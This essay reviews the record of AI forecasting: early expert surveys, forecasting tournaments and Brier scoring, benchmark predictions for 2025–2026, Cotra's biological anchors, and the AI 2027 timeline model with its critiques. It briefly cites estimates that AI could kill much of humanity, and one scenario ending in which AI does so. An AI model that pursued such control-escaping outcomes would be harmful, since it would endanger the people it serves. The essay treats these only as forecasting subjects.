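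Opinion was more divided than these quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said in more than 50. The first group's predictions had failed by 1992 and the second's by 2022, so the largest and most cautious group did best.

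Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI arriving in the coming decades, because many had learned from the earlier failures. The second boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that captured a specialist's rules for one narrow task. By 1986, one of them was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser's collection contains only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on extrapolating computer power. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel where senior scientists urged the field not to promise too much again.

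This weakens the common story that AI researchers have repeatedly predicted human-level machines and been wrong. The record is also thin, because 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection came from three sources: the field's founders, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in such a sample.

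Some people saw the difficulty at the time. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, one in which components worked in groups and no single part had a simple function. At the same event John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, listened to Minsky's predictions and asked how long he would have to wait. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the whole approach in a report for RAND. Muehlhauser, who had expected the report to be uninformed, judged it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer using those methods, and such claims now look wrong if read literally.

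The accurate sceptics included Shannon, a leading insider; Pierce, an engineer from a neighbouring field; and Dreyfus, a philosopher whom most AI researchers ignored. Muehlhauser guesses that if he had spent fewer than 15 hours reading about AI at the time, mostly work by optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their hopes. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He cannot be sure, because he already knew how the next fifty years had gone when he read Dreyfus.

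## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

The people who graded old predictions had to decide what the forecasters had meant, long afterwards and already knowing how events had turned out. The organisers of a forecasting tournament write questions that a later judge can answer, ask many people to put probabilities on the same outcomes, and choose a scoring rule before anyone knows the results. They can then compare the forecasters with each other and with a baseline, a simple method such as assuming that nothing will change. Muehlhauser found almost none of this in the old long-range studies.

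### The Brier score

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(f − x)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 90 per cent chance of winning an election. If the candidate wins, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the candidate loses, it is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25 every time. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all the questions.

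Under this rule, forecasters do best by stating what they really think. Someone who believes the chance is 70 per cent and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming certainty instead would worsen the expected score to 0.30.

A low score can mean little without a baseline to compare it with. If only one event in ten happens, a person who answers "zero" every time will average 0.10 without knowing anything.

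The Brier score also separates forecasters poorly when an event they thought unlikely happens. A forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.81, and a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.98. The logarithmic score is −ln(f), where f is the probability given to the event that occurred. It gives 2.3 and 4.6 for the same forecasts, so the penalty doubles.

### Experts on politics

From the late 1980s, Tetlock collected forecasts for his study Expert Political Judgment from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He asked, for example, whether a parliamentary majority would survive the next two elections, or whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay the same over five years. The forecasts looked one to 25 years ahead, but few of those for more than five years ahead had come due when he published the results in 2005.

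Specialists struggled to forecast better than people from other fields. They also had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of past rates when forecasting changes of leader, policy and the economy. Accuracy fell the further ahead they forecast, at a rate that varied by region, period and subject.

Many readers wrongly concluded from Tetlock's study that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Many also concluded that experts' accuracy falls to chance within five years, but when Muehlhauser looked up the scores, he found a smaller gap between short-range and longer-range accuracy than he had assumed. Tetlock later wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". But his study included hardly any ten-year forecasts, so it could not show that forecasting that far ahead was impossible.

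Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project identified people who forecast unusually well and called them superforecasters. Most of its questions looked one to six months ahead, so its results are weak evidence about forecasts decades ahead. A person can learn to judge whether a ceasefire will last until spring by making many such forecasts and seeing the results, but nobody gets that kind of practice with thirty-year forecasts.

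### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Some of the longest-range forecasts in Tetlock's research came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored two small sets of long-range forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988, 13 people had estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a similar list and judged 40 possible changes to national borders.

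The team used two baselines. One assumed no change. The other assigned every case a probability equal to the event's actual frequency over the period. This was a demanding standard because nobody could have known that frequency in advance. The table gives average Brier scores.

| Question | Share that happened | No change | Actual rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
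| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts on nuclear proliferation made more accurate forecasts than everyone else at 10 and 25 years. For the longest horizon, they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9 per cent to those that did not, compared with 52 and 13 per cent for non-experts. In 1997, one forecaster explained that many states could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred them, and that the places to worry about were South Asia and North Korea. Pakistan tested its first weapons the next year, and North Korea tested its first in 2006.

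Specialists in border disputes did no better than other forecasters, although both groups beat the baselines. Errors grew with the forecast horizon about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

This is some of the best evidence that people can put useful probabilities on events 25 years ahead, but it is narrow. Every case of proliferation came from three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, so the result could have changed if governments had made two or three decisions differently. The team also chose subjects that, unlike AI, change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and admitted to asking easy questions about a placid period.

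### The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, held a forecasting tournament on catastrophes. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part over four months in 2022, divided almost equally between superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, climate or disease. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about 2100.

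Participants forecast in four stages: first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It hoped that the two groups would persuade each other.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median AI expert put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 12 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2 per cent. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 per cent and 0.4 per cent. The specialists were more pessimistic in general, and four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

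Unlike Helmer's Delphi panels, the two groups did not converge after exchanging reasons, although they had more time, better incentives and direct discussion. That makes it a little more likely that some of the agreement in Helmer's panels came from pressure to join the majority.

### How the short-range questions turned out

By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Several were about benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems that researchers use to compare AI models. MATH contains mathematics competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. Another was when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. That happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, with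 figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025).

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3 per cent has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' forecast of 8.6 per cent has a score of 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. Under the logarithmic rule the scores are 3.8 and 2.5, which shows the experts' advantage much more clearly.

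The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI, but the institute found no significant difference between the groups across all the questions. This was partly because the experts, who expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, were too optimistic about the latter. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters.

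Individuals in both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat either a forecast of "no change" or a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of a group's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians still did not beat trend extrapolation.

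### Benchmark forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A survey at the start of 2025 drew people with a stronger interest in AI. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers and followers to forecast that progress to the end of the year, and 421 replied. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

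| Measure | At the time of forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
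| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The first few forecasts were less impressive than the starting scores suggest. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24 per cent and the best SWE-bench Verified score to about 72 per cent, so some respondents had less improvement left to predict. The forecasts were still good, and much better than those from the 2022 tournament, which had longer horizons.

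Respondents' forecasts were least accurate on revenue. The starting figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024, and many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple each year. Even tripling from a corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion, but revenue grew nearly fivefold.

Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected human-level machines later did slightly better than those who expected them soon, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will replace human workers, because they differ on how much a test score means for real work.

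The institute's own panel has been more cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of surveys of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Three of the panel's forecasts can already be compared with results.

In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The miss is smaller than it sounds because, as one reader pointed out, the hard set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

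The second used the "time horizon" of METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In spring 2026 the longest horizon for 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours.

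The third was about mathematics. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Spread evenly, that is about 6 per cent a year, since 1 − 0.94^15 is roughly 60 per cent. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs. A solution in the first 15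 months of a 15-year window was a large surprise on almost any reading of the forecast, although an early event does not by itself make a single 60 per cent forecast wrong.

Even people who expected fast progress underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted that the time horizon for 50 per cent success would rise from about five hours to 24 by December. Within weeks METR estimated it at 12 hours for a new model, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). By then the test had almost run out of hard tasks, and the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. She raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours.

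Cotra had also made ten forecasts about particular tasks for 2026, giving five about an 80 per cent chance and five about 20 per cent. In August she scored them early, with help from two AI models. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she judges that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had expected. Mathematics was furthest ahead, with several AI systems earning full marks at the 2026 Olympiad and AI agents settling more than a dozen open questions. Practical organising lagged: no AI had planned a 100-guest wedding, which she had given about a 20 per cent chance, and she could not tell whether one had managed a child's birthday party, which she had given about 80 per cent.

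Recent forecasts have thus often underestimated AI ability, whereas Kahn and the AI pioneers of the 1950s expected too much. This comparison is skewed because overly cautious forecasts can be proved wrong sooner. A forecast that something will take until 2040 can be proved too slow at any time before then, but a forecast that it will happen by 2035 cannot be proved too fast until 2035. Questions with a fixed date, such as those in the AI Digest survey, avoid this problem. The errors in that survey were more mixed, with two benchmarks underestimated by a wide margin, one overestimated and two almost exactly right. The type of task also matters, because most of these tests have clear right answers, which makes them easier to score and easier for AI companies to train for.

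### When the panel expects AI to outperform professionals

The panel's main timeline question is harder to check. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about a commercial AI system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do so on at least 90 per cent of economically valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

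In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80 per cent chance of agreement before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

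The 2050 date assumes that such AI comes this century, but news reports could easily quote it as the date by which experts think such AI is as likely as not. If the chance that it comes this century is 80 per cent, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is only about 40 per cent. On the experts' figures, the even-odds date is nearer 2057.

The question also depends on what the panel will believe. Members forecast whether a majority of them will agree that the system exists, which is different from forecasting whether it will exist. People can disagree about that long after the fact. The institute has already had to revise its account of an earlier question of this kind, according to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

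In 2022, superforecasters gave lower estimates of AI progress than experts did, but in this survey their estimates were slightly higher. Both groups had also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society since the summer of 2025, the superforecasters by about twice as much.

Two surveys followed in the summer. The latest, from 16 June to 7 July, asked about AI's benefits and produced no new timeline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 if AI progresses rapidly and 85 if it progresses slowly.

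The other survey, open from 19 May to 10 June, included a question on when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released them. Precise wording makes a question possible to score, but it can exclude events close to what the question was meant to capture.

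### Short-run accuracy and catastrophe

The institute had hoped to learn from the tournament's early questions whose view of catastrophe deserved more trust. It divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero.

Few of the early questions were about AI, and none covered the steps between a capable system and a disaster. A person can forecast AI test scores well and still misjudge whether companies will keep control of their models.

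Experts associate faster AI progress with greater risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that, in a survey of May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. People who were surprised by the speed of AI therefore have a reason to raise their estimates, but they cannot infer from their surprise whether the 2 and 10 per cent figures are right.

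Tetlock's forecasts from 1997 have a similar problem. The nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5 per cent, and the non-experts put it at 13 per cent. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had happened before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts. Their reputation would have suffered even though their judgment was the same. We cannot tell from the absence of an attack whether the yearly risk was one in twenty or one in a billion.

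Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, goes further. His course note *Pre-read* (2024) compares the tournament with forecasts of asteroid strikes and cites a draft in which he and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasting existential risk from AI is fundamentally meaningless. Astronomers can count craters and calculate orbits, but there is nothing comparable for AI. That is a strong reason to distrust any exact figure, but a weaker reason to ignore the estimates altogether, since a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety has to act on some view of the danger, even if it never states a number.

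More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

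## Models that predict when advanced AI will arrive

Some forecasters use models that calculate the arrival year of advanced AI from stated inputs and equations. Outsiders can check each step, as the Sussex group did with World3. They can't always do this when a member of an expert panel names a year. World3's critics asked where its numbers came from, how much its results changed when the assumptions did, what happened when the model was started from a past date, and whether its builders were making predictions at all. The same questions apply to AI timeline models. How their builders revise them also matters, because the leading forecasters now change their models several times a year.

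### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known timeline model of the early 2020s is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, written in 2020 at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when a company could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Her method has four steps.

1. Estimate how much computation the training would need. Engineers count it in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 of them. Nobody had direct evidence about transformative AI, so Cotra took several reference points from biology, the anchors. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. The largest counted all the computation in animal brains over the whole of evolution. She weighted the anchors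 and combined them into one probability distribution.
2. Estimate how much computation a company could buy each year, from trends in spending and in the price of chips.
3. Estimate how fast better algorithms reduce the requirement. An algorithm that needs half as many operations for the same result is worth as much as twice the hardware, so Cotra combined the two into "effective compute".
4. For each year, read off the probability that the requirement is no larger than what a company could afford.

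The resulting distribution had its median around 2050. A simplified version of the calculation shows which inputs matter:

years to wait = log(compute needed / compute now) / log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose advanced AI requires 10^12 times the compute GPT-3 used. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the wait is 12 / log10(3.6), or about 22 years. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, the wait is 12 / log10(10.7), or less than 12 years. Cotra's median was later than either estimate, partly because she assumed spending could not keep rising so quickly for decades.

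### The parameter that went wrong

Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had assumed growth of 3.6-fold a year. In 2025 John Crox compared their assumptions with Epoch AI's data and found that the actual rate was 10.7-fold a year. Both growth rates come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

| Source of growth in effective compute | Assumed, per year | Actual, per year |
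|---|---|---|
| Spending, chip prices and longer training | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Combined | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices, and so roughly foresaw the boom in data centres. They erred mainly on how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra relied chiefly on one study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement a year. She lowered that rate because she suspected that progress on transformative AI would be slower. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image program had become easy.

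Cotra acknowledged the weakness, writing, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." But her caution explains only part of the error, because the best evidence available in 2020 would still have given too late a date. In the simplified formula, the study's own rate of 1.7 would shorten the wait from 22 years to 18, while the actual rate of 3.0 would shorten it to 13.

When Crox put the corrected inputs into Davidson's model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging for forecasting, because a model that was nearly right in 2020 needed only one or two better numbers. His test is weaker than it seems because he judges the corrected date by how well it matches current opinion. The compute needed for transformative AI is still a guess, as the limits in World3 were, and growth data cannot confirm a threshold nobody has reached. Alexander had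 also helped write a forecast with a much earlier date, so he had some stake in the outcome.

His account of the critics is more useful. Many of them attacked the stranger anchors, but these hardly affected the result because the highest and lowest cancelled out. A version with only the human brain gives almost the same dates. The blogger Nostalgebraist was closer to the real problem in arguing that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two parameters, and mentioned algorithms almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used fixed values for her most important inputs when she should have used ranges. As a result, her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the current median. Cotra did let readers change the inputs, but a formal sensitivity analysis would probably have shown that the estimate for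 algorithms was the one to research.

### GATE, the nearest relative of World3

Davidson's version added a feedback loop that Cotra had left out. He divided AI research into many tasks and assumed that AI would gradually take them over, speeding up the research that produces better AI. This change moved the median arrival date ten years earlier.

GATE, a model Epoch AI released in 2025, extends the loop to the whole economy. As AI takes over more work, output rises, investors put more money into chips and research, and AI can take over more work. World3 has a similar reinforcing loop in its industrial capital, and both models treat the world as one economy. But GATE's investors look ahead and decide how much to spend, which is the kind of economic behaviour Nordhaus found missing from World3.

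AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that GATE, with its median settings, gives 2034 for human-level AI. It adds that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to model well what happens after AI has taken over all AI research. The Meadows team made a similar reservation about World3's results after a collapse begins, so these models are least reliable for the periods that worry readers most.

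### The calculation behind *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It is a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company automates programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence within about a year. In one ending the AI kills humanity, and in the other people keep control.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the calculations behind the story's first step, the arrival of a "superhuman coder". An AI meets this definition if a company could use 5 per cent of its computing budget to run 30 agents for every research engineer it has, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

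Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extrapolates METR's time horizons, the length of task an AI can complete with a given chance of success. METR estimates these by fitting a curve that relates task length to success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic used the 80 per cent horizon, which is stricter than the 50 per cent one. It stood at 15 minutes in March 2025, and they chose a doubling time of 4.5 months. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, but faster from 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, puts the doubling time at 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

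They then had to choose the shape of the curve. On an exponential path every doubling takes 4.5 months. On their superexponential path each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

exponential: 4.5 × n months

superexponential: 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 250 hours, or about a month and a half of work. Reaching that from 15 minutes takes ten doublings, which would take 45 months on the exponential path and 29 on the superexponential one. Lifland thought it would need a horizon of ten years of work, or about 20,000 hours, which would take 73 months on the exponential path and 37 on the superexponential one. Lifland gave each path a 45 per cent chance, while Jurkovic slightly favoured the exponential. Both gave a slowdown a 10 per cent chance.

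They argued for the superexponential path on the grounds that recent doublings had been faster and that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Every path also assumed that AI would speed up AI research, so even the "exponential" path grows faster than exponentially over calendar time.

The more complex method starts from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. It estimates when AI will match the best human scores, then adds the time needed to close several gaps between the benchmark and real work, such as handling large bodies of code or working without automatic feedback. Lifland's median guesses for the gaps add up to more than 40 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The professional forecasters at FutureSearch, who worked from the same list, came to about 75 months. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*,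 FutureSearch's own account, explains that an AI could do very well on RE-Bench and still be very far from a superhuman coder in a real company. Most of these numbers are judgments, because nobody can measure how long a gap takes to close until it has closed.

| Forecast of April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 | 2027 | None |
| RE-Bench and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
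| Overall judgment | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The figures are medians. The year in the title was one of the most likely single years in the models, but neither Lifland nor FutureSearch put the chance of a superhuman coder by then as high as 50 per cent. Lifland's overall range, meant to have an 80 per cent chance of containing the true date, ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the equations and the code, and mainly criticized the superexponential curve. The time each doubling takes shrinks fast enough that all the doublings together take no more than 45 months, however many are needed. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon at the end of 2028, just as von Foerster's equation reached an infinite population in 2026.

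The superexponential path makes the starting point almost irrelevant. If AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks in March 2025 instead of 15-minute ones, it would need about 36 more doublings to reach Jurkovic's threshold but would get there only 15 months later. When a reader tried this in the published code, 2026 remained the most likely year for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035. The forecast depends mostly on the assumed curve, since it changes so little when its main piece of data changes by a factor of 60 billion.

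titotal also ran the research speed-up backwards, as a critic of World3 had done with its starting date. The equation implied that AI research in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster, so the equation did not fit the forecasters' view of the recent past.

Some of the text did not match the code. The write-up described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, which showed them leveling off in 2026, but the simulation drew its dates from ranges the forecasters had picked by judgment. titotal first accused them of not disclosing these ranges, then withdrew the charge after finding them in a table. A graph the group had shared widely did not come from the model. Lifland and Jurkovic now report another mistake on their page, in the formula for the research speed-up. In their example, AI should have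 made research 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Correcting the formula moved the median forecast by about nine months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding errors and agreed that the graph was misleading. They defended the main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. A revised version of the model still put the probability at 25 to 40 per cent. They argued that no usable forecast of advanced AI can rest on data alone, and that publishing the least bad model available lets other people improve it. In reply, titotal argued that a weak model can be worse than none if people base major decisions on it, and that people should choose plans that work in very different futures.

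Other readers were similarly divided. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's critique but finds it too strict about how closely a forecast must match past data. In *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, a reader who had tried the code before the critique appeared recalls setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero. Lifland calculated that this change made a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 much less likely, though the probability stayed above 10 per cent.

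titotal was right about the curve and the code, and the forecasters had a good answer on RE-Bench. A curve fitted freely to the scores implied that AI had nearly reached its ceiling, at about half the level of a good human solution. titotal did not believe this either, but used it to show that such fits are worthless. The forecasters had assumed a much higher ceiling, and by the end of 2025 the best score had almost doubled.

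Later measurements also allow a rough test of the time horizon paths. The table leaves out the research speed-up and gives 80 per cent horizons, starting from 15 minutes in March 2025.

| Date | Doubling every 7.5 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 0.9 hours | 2.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| March 2027 | 2.3 hours | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| March 2028 | 7 hours | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
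| December 2028 | 16 hours | 256 hours | Infinite |

METR measured 3.1 hours in spring 2026. This is strong evidence against the slow path, which extends the trend since 2019, and against the view that the forecasters had exaggerated the recent pace. It doesn't distinguish between the other two paths, because they differ by less than an hour in May 2026 and the measurements are much less precise than that. Cotra explains on Planned Obsolescence that METR often has to estimate how long its longest tasks would take a person. As with World3, the curves are close together over the period with data and separate afterwards.

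### Revisions up to November 2026

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new version gave a superhuman coder between three and five years later than the old one, and the group attributed the change mainly to better modelling instead of new evidence. Compared with the old superexponential case, it itemised a delay of five years:

- about two years because AI would speed up research less before it could take over all coding
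- about one year because computing power and staff would grow more slowly
- about one year because experiments need computing power, which the old model had ignored
- about one year from other new estimates, mostly of time horizons

The largest item included an assumption the forecasters had not known they were making. In the old equations, each software improvement was no harder to find than the last. Varying the inputs would not have exposed this mistake, because it was in the model's structure. The Sussex group had also looked for faults in World3's structure.

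Over the next year the dates moved back again. From December the group mostly forecast when AI would reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
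| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Not in the published table | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives earlier dates mainly because measured time horizons were growing faster than the group had assumed. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. This second change was a matter of judgment, since nobody can measure that threshold.

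By August the forecasters doubted that they could base the forecast on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simple version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in the summer of 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

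The result still depends on uplift, which is hard to measure. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other two inputs, an uplift of 4 gives an automated coder in autumn 2027 and 1.04 gives spring 2030. Kokotajlo took some confidence from the agreement between uplift, time horizons and company revenue. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the forecasters concede in the August update that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

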